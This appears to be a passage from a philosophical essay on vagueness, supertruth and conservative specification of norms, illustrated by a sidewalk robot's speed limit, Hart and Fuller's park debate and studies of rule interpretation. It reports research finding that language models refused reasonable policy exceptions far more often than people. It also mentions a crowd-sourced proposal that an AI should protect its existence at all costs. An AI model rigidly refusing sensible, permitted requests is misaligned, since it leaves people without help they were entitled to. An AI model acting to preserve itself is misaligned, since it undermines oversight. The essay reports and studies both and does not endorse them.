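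A specification can use the formula v ≤ d even if it doesn't mean "safe", as long as the formula accepts nothing unsafe. But Fodor and Lepore also point out that stipulating a claim doesn't make it true. For example, people can count ketchup as a vegetable for school lunches, or separated husbands as bachelors for a census. Likewise, an operator can stipulate that 1.5 m/s "counts as safe", but this is no evidence that the speed is safe on any reasonable reading.

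### Writing the bounds down

Stipulation is still the simplest way to fix the set. Arias, Törmä and colleagues (2022), in *Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming*, apply it to a building regulation that requires every window to be more than 0.60 metres wide, except that in a "small" room it may be between 0.50 and 0.60 metres. The regulation as they quote it doesn't define "small", so they stipulated that a room under 10 m² is small and a room over 20 m² is not. They wrote the rule in s(CASP), a logic programming system that can return several alternative answers, called models, to one query. The program returns "small" for a 5 m² room and "big" for a 25 m² room. For a 15 m² room it returns both answers, each with the assumption behind it.

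A conservative checker would accept a window in the 15 m² room only if it complied in both models, so the window would have to be wider than 0.60 metres. The checker would require the same in a 25 m² room. Only the bound of 10 m² affects which windows it accepts, so the author has to defend that bound. If someone could reasonably deny that a 9 m² room is small, the checker is accepting windows it should refuse. The bound of 20 m² only separates doubtful windows from clear violations.

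The program has two weaknesses as an account of vagueness. First, it also returns both answers for five rooms whose sizes nobody has entered, although measuring them would settle some of those cases. Second, it chooses separately for each room whether the room counts as small. If the hotel also had a 12 m² room, one model would make the 15 m² room small and the 12 m² room not small, which breaks a penumbral connection. This is harmless while the checker looks at one room at a time, but it could cause false refusals under a rule that compares rooms. Using one threshold for all the rooms would prevent this.

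### Official guidance

Bounds carry more authority when they come from a public body. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how American agencies turn vague statutes into precise requirements through rulemaking, advisory opinions and interpretive guidance. Legislators sometimes leave wording vague deliberately, so that people who prefer different readings can vote for the same text, or because circumstances may change. Later guidance can remove sharpenings from the admissible set. If a transport authority ruled that 0.5 m/s at two metres is safe, the residents' limit would no longer be an admissible reading of that authority's norm.

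In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) measured how much difference fuller guidance makes. They used 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a large discussion forum whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade. A language model audited each decision three times, using a different version of the same rules each time. It judged whether the rules could support the decision and whether they could also support the opposite one. A decision counted as ambiguous if the rules could support either outcome.

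| Version of the rules | Ambiguous decisions | Defensible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% | 98.0% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% | 98.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions. The improvement was mostly in decisions to remove a post, where ambiguity fell from 32.0% with titles alone to 10.2% with either of the longer versions. O'Herlihy and Català explain that moderators need a specific rule to remove a post, but can approve one as long as it breaks no rule.

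The full text of the rules excluded sharpenings that the titles had left open. Anyone who builds a set of sharpenings from a norm's headline will therefore include some that the full norm rules out, making the specification needlessly strict. However, the moderators had already written the full text, so an auditor who saw only "No questions seeking professional advice" was missing information about the rule. At least part of the drop in ambiguity therefore reflects ignorance rather than vagueness. The study also didn't list the competing readings or test whether the remaining ones were right, and a badly drafted exception could reduce ambiguity as much as a good one. One lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, made all the ambiguity judgments, and the human check covered only 30 cases. Even with the full text, the model found 7.4% of decisions ambiguous, on a forum with unusually mature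 rules.

### A panel of reasonable interpreters

If no authority has ruled on what a norm means, an author can ask several interpreters and treat the cases on which they all agree as clear. One group of researchers built such panels from language models. They call an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the text of the rule, has some legal or practical support, and reaches its verdict without contradiction. Their rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, a list of principles such as "minimize overall threats to humanity".

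He and colleagues had one panel of five models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy. This was one of twelve adapted from the principles judges use to read statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. A shared strategy usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

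For a conservative specification, agreement among interpreters can be misleading if they were all told to read the norm narrowly. That instruction excludes broad readings, and if those readings were reasonable, the clearly permitted region wrongly expands to include unclear cases.

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules. Their second panel was a single model that applied each of the twelve strategies in turn, while another model rewrote five disputed rules to reduce the disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy:

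D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. D is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. These are the averages over the 5,000 conversations:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
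| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Supertruth requires unanimity, and a single dissenter among twelve gives D = 0.41. The averages for the rule on overall threats therefore imply that the panel was divided in at least 41% of conversations before the revision and in at most 8% afterwards. Most of the seven people who compared these revisions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the first three revisions turn a duty to act into a duty to refrain. A reply about pruning roses neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it satisfies the revised rule but breaks the original on a strict reading.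 The revision increased agreement partly by dropping that strict reading.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc and that more consistent judgments need not match what the rule's author intended. A panel of models may also share blind spots. All five models in the first panel tended towards broad readings, and they came from only three developers. One panel member forbidding an act is a reason to look for a sharpening that forbids it, but unanimous approval is weaker evidence that no sharpening forbids it. The panel also judges individual conversations, so anyone who wants a general rule has to infer the sharpenings from examples.

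### Who may choose

Choosing the set is partly a value judgment. Some sharpenings can be excluded without appealing to values. For example, anyone who calls it safe for the robot to pass a person at 20 m/s from half a metre away has misunderstood the word. Whether to exclude the residents' limit does depend on values. The residents and the operator could agree about stopping distances, the odds of a fall and how people ordinarily use "safe", and still disagree about whether a pass that frightens someone without touching them is safe, or how much delay is worth accepting to prevent it. An action must count as safe under every sharpening in the set, so whoever adds one can block some of the robot's actions, and whoever excludes one can expose other people to a risk they consider unreasonable. The operator profits from excluding strict limits, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone.

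Letting everyone contribute creates a different problem. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which He and colleagues discuss, about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on principles for a language model. One proposal was that the AI must protect its existence at all costs. An unserious proposal usually loses a vote, but if every proposal became a sharpening, one prankster who suggested v ≤ 0 could stop the robot permanently. Some filter is necessary, and as He and colleagues note, it has to distinguish bad faith from a legitimate but unpopular view.

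The criteria that He and colleagues give for a reasonable interpretation would be a sensible start. The limit v ≤ 0 fails because a norm about passing pedestrians at a safe speed presupposes that some passing speed is safe. The residents' limit passes if they can support it with a reason connected to safety, such as the time a person with a walking frame needs to step aside, even if most pedestrians would choose a higher limit. The criteria don't cover cases where several groups' limits pass but differ widely. He and colleagues also point out that lawmaking usually comes with elections, judicial review and public documentation, and that participatory projects for writing AI rules have no comparable safeguards. Documentation is probably the easiest of these to copy. If the operator published the limits it had rejected and its reasons, the residents could challenge an omission before the robot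 passed their door.

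## Vagueness about where the clear cases end

So far, the lowest admissible flat limit on the robot's speed has been exactly 1.0 m/s. Anyone who accepts that limit as a reasonable reading of "safe" can hardly reject 0.99 m/s, or 0.98 after that. But v ≤ 0 is plainly not a reasonable reading, so limits stop being admissible somewhere on the way down, and nobody can say where. A speed is clearly safe only if every admissible sharpening permits it, so nobody can say where the clearly safe speeds end either. "Clearly safe" seems to have borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

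Bobzien's *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?* describes three men. Curly is clearly bald and Moe is clearly a borderline case. Larry has more hair than Curly and less than Moe, and it is unclear whether he is clearly bald or borderline. Fine thought that most vague words, if not all, have cases like Larry. In 1923, Bertrand Russell had already used this point against a policy much like conservative specification, which tries to be precise by applying no word at all to the doubtful cases. In a passage quoted in Wright's *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, he objects that this doubtful area "itself is not accurately definable", so the vagueness returns when we try to mark it off.

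### Letting sharpenings disagree about admissibility

The definitely operator can't represent Larry if there is a single fixed set of admissible sharpenings, because the sharpenings then all agree about which sentences are definitely true. So if A is definitely true, it is definitely definitely true, and if A is not definitely true, it is definitely not definitely true. Fine notes that the resulting logic is S5, a standard system for reasoning about necessity. In S5, every man either definitely is a clear case of baldness or definitely isn't.

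The usual remedy is to let admissibility vary from one sharpening to another. An accessibility relation specifies which sharpenings are admissible relative to each sharpening. DA is true at a sharpening if A is true at every sharpening accessible from it. Nearly everyone requires each sharpening to be accessible from itself, so that whatever is definitely safe is safe. With no further requirement, the logic is the weaker system T, in which both of the S5 inferences can fail.

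Fine defines the accessibility relation between infinite sequences that he calls boundaries. A boundary starts with one complete specification, followed by a set of specifications that contains it, then a set of such sets that contains the first set, and so on. For the robot, a boundary might start with the limit 1.0, followed by the range from 0.9 to 1.1, and then a collection of ranges that includes that one. Boundary B is accessible from boundary A if B's first term is a member of A's second term, B's second term is a member of A's third, and so on. A sentence is true without qualification if it is true at every admissible boundary.

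### How repeated "definitely" shrinks the region

Suppose the robot has plenty of clearance, so that only flat limits matter, and suppose that relative to any limit, the limits within 0.1 m/s of it are admissible. Start from v ≤ 1.0. The accessible limits run from 0.9 to 1.1, so the fastest definitely safe speed is 0.9 m/s. A speed is definitely definitely safe only if it is also definitely safe relative to the 0.9 limit, from which 0.8 is accessible. That leaves speeds up to 0.8. After n repetitions of "definitely", the condition is

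v ≤ 1.0 − 0.1n.

Ten repetitions leave only standing still, and eleven leave nothing.

This result depends heavily on the step size. The table compares the fixed step with two others. In one, the strictest accessible limit is always a tenth lower than the current limit. In the other, it is always halfway between the current limit and 0.8.

| Repetitions of "definitely" | Fixed step of 0.1 (m/s) | A tenth lower (m/s) | Halfway to 0.8 (m/s) |
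|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 11 | nothing | 0.31 | 0.80 |

If each step lowers the cutoff by a tenth of its value, every speed above zero is eventually excluded, but standing still never is. If each step moves the cutoff halfway to 0.8 m/s, speeds up to 0.8 m/s are never excluded. The meaning of "safe" doesn't determine which column is right.

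The fixed step is also implausible because eleven repetitions can leave nothing only if some chain of accessible sharpenings leads to one that forbids even standing still. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, calls a sentence absolutely definite if it stays true however often we put "definitely" in front of it. His example is a man with no hair. Our use of "bald" rules out counting him as not bald, so no chain of sharpenings, however long, reaches one on which he isn't bald. Passing someone at 0.1 m/s with two metres to spare may well be an equally absolute case of safety. If so, the region can shrink to 0.1 m/s but no further, though deliveries at that speed would be very slow.

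### Fara's argument

The shrinking region is a minor problem compared with the one Delia Graff Fara raised. She argued that higher-order vagueness leads many theorists into contradiction. These theorists say there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe speeds because there are borderline cases in between, and they take borderline sentences to be neither true nor false.

Consider a thousand speeds, from 0.01 m/s to 10 m/s in steps of 0.01, and let S(n) mean that n centimetres per second is safe. S(1) is true and S(1000) is false. Fara (2003), in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls the claim that something always separates the definite cases from the definite non-cases a gap principle. For "safe", it is the claim that a definitely safe speed never comes right before a definitely unsafe one:

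DS(n) → ¬D¬S(n+1).

But there is no visible line between the definitely safe speeds and the rest either. A theorist who explains the first missing line by borderline cases has to explain this one in the same way, with a gap principle for "definitely safe":

DDS(n) → ¬D¬DS(n+1).

The same reasoning supports a gap principle for "definitely definitely safe", and so on upwards.

The argument also needs the rule that DA follows from A, which Fine accepted. The derivation then runs backwards from the fastest speed, much as it does for the thousand Christmas trees in Fara's chapter of Égré and Klinedinst's *Vagueness and Language Use* (2011):

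| Line | Justification |
|---|---|
| ¬S(1000) | 10 m/s is not safe |
| D¬S(1000) | from A to DA |
| ¬DS(999) | gap principle for "safe" |
| D¬DS(999) | from A to DA |
| ¬DDS(998) | gap principle for "definitely safe" |
| … | … |
| ¬D⁹⁹⁹S(1) | gap principle for "safe" with 998 "definitely"s |

But S(1) is true, and applying the rule to it 999 times gives D⁹⁹⁹S(1), which contradicts the last line. The contradiction arises because each of the 999 gap principles requires a new speed between the two ends of the series, and only 998 are available.

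Wright had reached a similar result in *Is higher order vagueness coherent?* (1992) from a single gap principle for "definitely F". He used the rule that whatever follows from premises that all begin with "definitely" is definitely true. Cobreros notes, crediting Richard Heck, that Wright's reasoning goes beyond what supervaluationists accept. Fara's argument is harder for them to answer because it uses only reasoning they accept.

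The contradiction arises only with a very large number of orders, so, as Bobzien points out, a theory with only a few avoids the paradox. With three gap principles, the derivation above stops at the conclusion that 9.97 m/s is not definitely definitely definitely safe, which nobody would dispute. But such a theory has a sharp line at the next order up.

### Replies that keep the hierarchy

Varzi's definition of validity, on which an argument must preserve truth at each sharpening, blocks the step from A to DA. Cobreros thinks that someone who believes in truth-value gaps can't use this definition, because every sentence is either true or false at any one sharpening. He proposes an intermediate notion, regional validity. An argument is regionally valid if it preserves regional truth, and a sentence is regionally true at a sharpening if it is true at every sharpening accessible from there.

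In the fixed-step example, the limits accessible from 1.0 run from 0.9 to 1.1, and all of them permit 0.85 m/s, so "0.85 is safe" is regionally true at 1.0. But "0.85 is definitely safe" is not regionally true there, because it is false at the 0.9 limit, from which 0.8 is accessible. So the rule from A to DA fails, and Fara's derivation stops at its second line. Cobreros gives a model with four objects and four sharpenings in which all the gap principles the argument needs are regionally true at one sharpening, while the first object is absolutely tall and the last is absolutely not tall. One object can now be a borderline case at several orders, so the objects no longer run out.

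Fara replies in her chapter that the model proves little. Cobreros needs the accessibility relation between sharpenings to be non-transitive, so that two steps can lead somewhere that one step can't, but Fara finds no account of what makes one sharpening accessible from another. She also argues that gap theorists must accept the rule whatever model they choose. On their view, a borderline sentence is not true, so if A is true, A is not borderline. To be true and not borderline is just to be definitely true, so DA follows from A.

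That second argument is strong against anyone who explains borderline cases by truth-value gaps, but weaker against someone who uses D only to mean "permitted by every limit we consider admissible" and offers no theory of truth.

Incurvati and Schlöder (2021) report in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism* that regional validity is becoming the consensus answer to Fara's paradox, but that Elia Zardini has derived another higher-order paradox without using the rule from A to DA. Incurvati and Schlöder keep that rule and instead reject the principle that if a conditional and its antecedent are both definite, so is its consequent. On their account, one may still infer DB after asserting both D(A → B) and DA, but the corresponding if-then sentence is not a law of logic.

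Other arguments are meant to show that even an endless hierarchy has a sharp line between the cases that are borderline at some order and those that are borderline at none. They rely on Brouwer's Principle, that every truth is definitely not definitely false. In the models above, the principle holds if accessibility is symmetric, meaning that if one sharpening is accessible from another, the reverse is also true. Any two linked sharpenings then lead, by some number of steps, to the same sharpenings, so the same speeds are absolutely safe at both, and "absolutely safe" has no borderline cases. Without symmetry, the absolutely safe speeds can differ. Suppose that from one sharpening we can reach a second, which permits 0.5 m/s and leads nowhere else, and a third, which forbids it. Then 0.5 m/s is absolutely safe at the second but not at the first, and at the first it is borderline whether it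 is absolutely safe. Rejecting Brouwer's Principle therefore allows vagueness at every level, but it also means accepting that a speed might be safe without its being definite that it isn't definitely unsafe.

Bobzien defends the inference from DA to DDA, which many philosophers regard as incompatible with higher-order vagueness. She distinguishes two notions of clarity. If clarity is concealable, something can be clear even when it is unclear whether it is clear. If clarity is self-revealing, any trace of doubt means that the case isn't clear. On this second notion, "this is undoubtedly sterling silver" and "it is doubtful whether this is undoubtedly sterling silver" contradict each other, as many people feel they do. Fara objects that the inference implies that a borderline case of "definitely safe" is not definitely safe. We would then be saying both that the case could be counted either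 way and that it is not definitely safe.

This is unobjectionable as a policy for the robot, since doubt about whether a speed is clearly safe is a good reason to exclude it. But self-revealing clarity doesn't prevent the region from shrinking. It requires accessibility to be transitive, and if accessibility links limits 0.1 m/s apart in a chain, transitivity makes the whole chain accessible in one step. A single "definitely" then removes everything repeated ones would have removed.

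### Wright's case that the hierarchy is an illusion

By the later paper, Wright had concluded that higher-order vagueness doesn't exist. He opposes what he calls the buffering view, which holds that a zone of borderline cases separates the safe speeds from the unsafe ones, a further zone separates the safe speeds from the borderline ones, and so on forever. People believe this partly because the change from safe to unsafe looks perfectly smooth.

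Wright replies that buffers can't explain smoothness. If borderline speeds are neither safe nor unsafe, putting them in the middle replaces one boundary with two. If a borderline speed might be safe, calling it borderline leaves open whether anything has changed. A smooth change doesn't need vague language either. As a boy grows from five feet to six, we can describe him at successive dates as exactly five feet tall, five feet give or take an inch, exactly five feet one, and so on. All of these descriptions are precise, and no two neighbouring ones conflict.

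Wright adds a paradox about absolute definiteness. If a speed is absolutely safe, it is absolutely true that it is absolutely safe, so "absolutely" obeys a rule that defenders of the hierarchy reject for "definitely". If the gap principles are also absolutely true, a contradiction much like Fara's follows. Cobreros's model offers a way to avoid it, because the model's gap principles are not absolutely true. They all hold at one sharpening, but some fail at sharpenings two steps away.

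The more important part of Wright's case is that a borderline case is one about which people can't reach a stable verdict. Calling a shade borderline red therefore describes, roughly, the people judging it rather than the shade itself. Purple, by contrast, is a colour between red and blue with a character of its own. If this is right, "safe" and "borderline safe" don't divide speeds into two neighbouring kinds, and it makes no sense to ask whether the line between them is vague.

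Wright's criticism of the buffers is persuasive, but it doesn't establish where the clearly permitted region ends. He expects that a ban on classifying the borderline cases, like the one Russell imagined, would not produce precision, because people have no settled idea of which cases to leave out. An author who follows him could study where pedestrians start to hesitate or disagree, but would still have to decide how much hesitation is too much.

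### Replacing the norm with a stronger, precise one

Fine considered something close to conservative specification at the end of his 1975 paper. Suppose higher-order vagueness ends at some stage, so that no borderline cases remain after enough repetitions of "definitely". Then we could replace any vague sentence with a precise one that entails it by putting that many "definitely"s in front. "This speed is safe" would become "this speed is definitely … definitely safe", and a machine that obeyed the second would never violate the first.

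He found the method unsatisfactory because we may be unable to say how many repetitions are enough. Even if we could, we might not understand the result, since our intuitions seem to fail after the second or third order. The method also treats every sentence alike, which can destroy penumbral connections. For example, the blob on the border of pink and red is definitely either pink or red, but after the replacement it is neither.

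The robot's designer can manage the last problem by reasoning with the original words and applying the stronger condition only to the chosen act. The other two are more serious. In the fixed-step example, a designer who stops at the third order gets a limit of 0.7 m/s, and one who insists on the eleventh gets a robot that isn't allowed even to stand still. Fine's closing remark is more helpful. He points out that even if "small", applied to numbers, were vague at every order, we could still make it precise, so a designer can choose a number without working through the orders.

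### Whether a stipulated limit escapes the problem

The formula v ≤ 0.9 has no borderline cases, because the specification's author chose the number. But the specification is meant to keep the robot within the norm, and it does so only if every speed up to 0.9 m/s is safe. That condition is still as vague as the word "safe". If it is unclear whether a limit of 0.85 m/s is admissible, it is also unclear whether the specification is conservative at all.

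The author can make the claim clearly true by lowering the number. In the fixed-step example, 0.5 m/s is still safe after five repetitions of "definitely", which is more than most people can follow. The author can choose a speed well below the edge of the clear cases without locating that edge, much as engineers leave margins for physical uncertainty. At 0.5 m/s, ten metres of pavement take 20 seconds instead of 10. Some of that delay is probably unnecessary, but because the edge is vague, nobody can say exactly how much.

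A published limit can also change the norm it was supposed to conform to. Wright describes a child who sorts toy bricks into red and blue bins and puts the reddish purples in with the reds. If he is then given a purple bin, he will put bricks in it that he was content to call red. Similarly, once a city posts a limit of 0.5 m/s for robots, people may start calling 0.6 m/s unsafe simply because it breaks the rule. An author who later consults ordinary usage would then find a stricter norm than the first author did, although the pavements are no more dangerous.

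## Whether clear cases depend on the rule's purpose

An author who sets the robot's limit well inside the range of clearly safe speeds assumes that those speeds will stay clearly safe. Some legal philosophers would question this because they hold that words alone never make a case clear. In their view, a case seems clear only because we know, or assume, what the rule is for. If they are right, a change of circumstances can make a clear case doubtful even though everyone still uses the word "safe" as before.

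### Hart's core and Fuller's truck

The dispute goes back to an exchange in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. His argument has three steps:

1. People can regulate conduct by general rules only if the words in those rules have some standard instances that nobody doubts.
2. A car is a standard instance of "vehicle".
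3. So the rule forbids cars, and anyone who knows the language can tell this without asking what the rule is for.

Hart called a rule's standard instances its core and the debatable cases around them its penumbra. In his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are in the penumbra, where the wording doesn't settle the case and a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. An author who specified this rule conservatively would admit people on foot and refuse both cars and bicycles.

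The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected to the idea of the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If words alone made cases clear, the rule would plainly ban anything that was plainly a vehicle.
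2. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is not plain that the rule bans it.
3. So words alone do not make cases clear.
4. An ordinary car seems clear because keeping it out serves any purpose the rule is likely to have, such as quiet or the safety of people on foot.

In his other example, a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Although only the passenger has slept, Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the other man and release the passenger without being unfaithful to the law, because the statute is aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom.

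The fourth step of Fuller's argument is close to supertruth. He says that we can sometimes apply a statute without working out its exact purpose, because the case falls under it however we formulate that purpose. Each candidate purpose is like a sharpening, and a case is clear when the verdict is the same under all of them. So Fuller accepts that there are clear cases but disagrees with Hart about what has to agree before a case counts as clear.

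### Clear words, clear law and clearly right results

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that Fuller's example works only because the truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought that the rule stood in their way. We understand "vehicle" well enough before we know the rule's purpose, and that is how we notice that banning the truck would be silly. (Schauer prefers the station example, since a truck bolted to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, whereas the passenger is asleep as a matter of physiology.)

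On this view, the wording of a rule can settle a case badly. A legal system can then let officials depart from the wording, or it can accept some bad results rather than trust judges and police officers to rewrite rules whenever they think they know better. American courts have done both. Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system may use purpose to separate a rule's core from its penumbra, but Fuller's stronger claim that every legal system must do so remained in dispute.

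Brian Tamanaha, a legal theorist who had sided with Hart, changed his mind while reading Schauer. In Jotwell's *Another Ride on Vehicles in the Park* (2010), he points out that a baby stroller easily meets the dictionary definition of a vehicle as a means of conveyance. If Schauer were right, strollers would be a problem case for a park's ban on vehicles, because the words ban them and the result would be absurd. But it would not occur to any police officer or judge that the rule covers strollers or wheelchairs. Tamanaha concludes that the rule's purpose shapes how we read it before any doubt can arise.

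A reader of Tamanaha's blog post *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (2008) objected that dictionary definitions only approximate what words mean. The reader argued that if you told a woman in the park you liked her vehicle, she would think of her car, not her stroller, so Hart can allow strollers in the park on linguistic grounds alone. The reader added that a ban on "wheeled contraptions" would probably cover strollers, although its purpose would be much the same. Tamanaha answered that people disagree about ordinary usage (he thinks a bicycle is obviously a vehicle, and Hart wasn't sure) and that judges do consult dictionaries.

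The reader's objection is persuasive for an ordinary park sign, but it fails when the law supplies its own definition. *The "No Vehicles in the Park" riddle solved by the U.S. Code* (Blackman, 2010) cites the United States Code's definition of "vehicle", which includes every carriage or other contrivance that people use, or could use, for transport on land. A stroller is a vehicle under that definition, regardless of ordinary usage, but a park ranger would still be unlikely to turn one away.

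Calling a case clear can thus mean that competent speakers agree about whether the words apply, that lawyers agree about what the law requires, or that people agree about what ought to happen. Several of Schauer's cases show how these come apart:

| Case | What the words imply | What the law does | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family arrives at the park in a pickup truck for a picnic | Keep it out | Keeps it out | Keep it out |
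| A parent pushes a stroller into the park | Keep it out, on a dictionary or statutory definition | Lets it in | Let it in |
| Patriots want the memorial truck | Keep it out | Disputed | Probably let it in |
| A man kills his grandfather, whose will names him as heir (*Riggs v. Palmer*, 1889) | He inherits | He doesn't inherit | He doesn't inherit |
| Someone files on 31 December, when the deadline is "prior to December 31" (*United States v. Locke*, 1985) | Too late | Too late | Accept the filing |

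Only the pickup truck is a clear case in every sense. An author who writes down what the words clearly permit may therefore include acts that the law forbids or that nobody would defend.

### What people count as breaking a rule

In 2020, researchers ran four studies, in Portuguese and with mostly Brazilian volunteers, to test Fuller's and Hart's guesses about how people understand rules. The first study asked 272 participants about a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't bother customers. Nearly everyone (97%) said that a customer with a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and only 7% said so of a customer with a goldfish. But participants split almost evenly on a guide dog, with 48% saying that it broke the rule. The odds that participants said the rule was broken rose by 57% for each point, on a seven-point scale, by which they agreed more that the thing was a dog, and by 30% for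 each point by which they agreed more that it bothered customers.

In the second study, 200 people judged possible violations of four rules, including the ban on vehicles and a homeowner's ban on wearing shoes in the house, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the shoe rule without defeating its purpose, while a barefoot guest with muddy feet defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The predicted probability that people would see a violation was 62% for cases like the new shoes and 22% for cases like the muddy feet. The wording counted for more than the purpose, as Hart would expect, but people were not close to unanimous about either kind of case.

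The third study used 24 deliberately borderline cases. In one, the law bans sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictates a message to his phone. Separate groups, 175 people in all, judged whether the driver's act fitted the wording, whether he deserved blame and whether he broke the law. Judgments of law-breaking correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments of whether the act fitted the wording (0.55).

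The researchers suspected that the way they asked the question had made people more literal in the earlier studies. In the fourth study, 364 people rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule, from 1 to 7. Some of them also had to say, at the same time, whether the person was morally to blame:

| Question put to participants | Wording broken, purpose respected | Wording respected, purpose defeated |
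|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Question about blame as well | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People who answered spontaneously treated the two kinds of case alike. Those who could express their moral view separately applied the rule more literally. One proposed explanation is that the ordinary concept of a rule includes both wording and purpose. Another is that the concept includes only wording, and that people misapply it when they don't want to condemn someone who has done no harm.

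Time to reflect also seems to make people rely more on a rule's wording and less on its purpose. In a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and others, some participants had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Breaking the wording raised the share of "broke the rule" answers by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Defeating the purpose raised it by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group.

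These results are useful to anyone who collects clear cases by asking people, though they don't establish whether Hart or Fuller was right about law. People agreed almost unanimously when a rule's wording and purpose supported the same answer. When the two supported different answers, people's judgments depended partly on how long they had to think and what else the researchers asked them. An author who wants cases that stay clear under different ways of asking can look for acts that fit both the rule's wording and its purpose.

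### How language models weigh text against purpose

Researchers increasingly put such questions to language models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects are vehicles, and got answers reasonably close to people's. That experiment tested only how GPT understands the word "vehicle". *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tests whether models also respond to a rule's purpose. In one of its stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers. A blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a naughty monkey.

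A model might have memorized the published results for such stories, so the researchers wrote a new set. They gave the old and new stories to 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data predated the new set. Both wording and purpose influenced every model's verdicts, as they did people's. People and models also gave the wording less weight in the new stories, although the researchers had written the two sets to match and had predicted no difference. Among people, the effect of breaking the wording fell only slightly, from 3.08 to 2.78 points on a seven-point scale. Still, something in the descriptions of the cases had changed how literally people read the rule, and the researchers found it hard to identify.

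More reasoning made no detectable difference to the verdicts of most of the newer models, including GPT-5.5. The effect of the wording shrank for Claude Sonnet 5 as its reasoning effort increased, whereas it grew for people who had to wait. Some models also changed their verdicts when told they had only four seconds, although this instruction has no bearing on how they compute an answer. Most models varied less from run to run than people varied from one another, so a panel of interpreters made up of repeated runs would look more united than a human panel.

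A different experiment seems to contradict these findings. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) asked 303 people and 13 models what they would do when a policy gave a poor result. In one case, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to spend more than $10. The flour costs $10.01, and 92% of the people would buy it. Most would also refund a customer whose shirt arrived torn, although the shop takes back shirts only in their original condition. The models mostly refused in both cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of policy and violation, and less often than Google's more flexible models in 48.

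Nunes and colleagues asked whether the rule was broken, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked for a decision. The answers can differ because someone can believe that driving through a red light to help a person who has fainted breaks the rule but is still right, and 83% of participants would do it. Nunes and colleagues also told their participants what each rule was for, while the torn-shirt scenario gives only the policy. A model may well recognize a stated purpose and still not act on one it has to work out itself.

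Training can change this. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and fine-tuning on just 50 written explanations reduced it to 15.9. The explanations also helped in scenarios unlike the training examples, where the gap was 23.6 points. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how rigid current models are, but they suggest that training on explanations generalizes to new cases better than training on yes-or-no answers.

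People can depart from a rule's wording for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied what precedent required and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, though sympathy was legally irrelevant. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had. Because sympathy had nothing to do with the law's purpose, GPT-4o's more rigid approach was arguably better in this case.

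### A clearly permitted speed on ice

The dangerous cases for a conservative specification are those like the muddy feet or the monkey, which follow the rule's wording but cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

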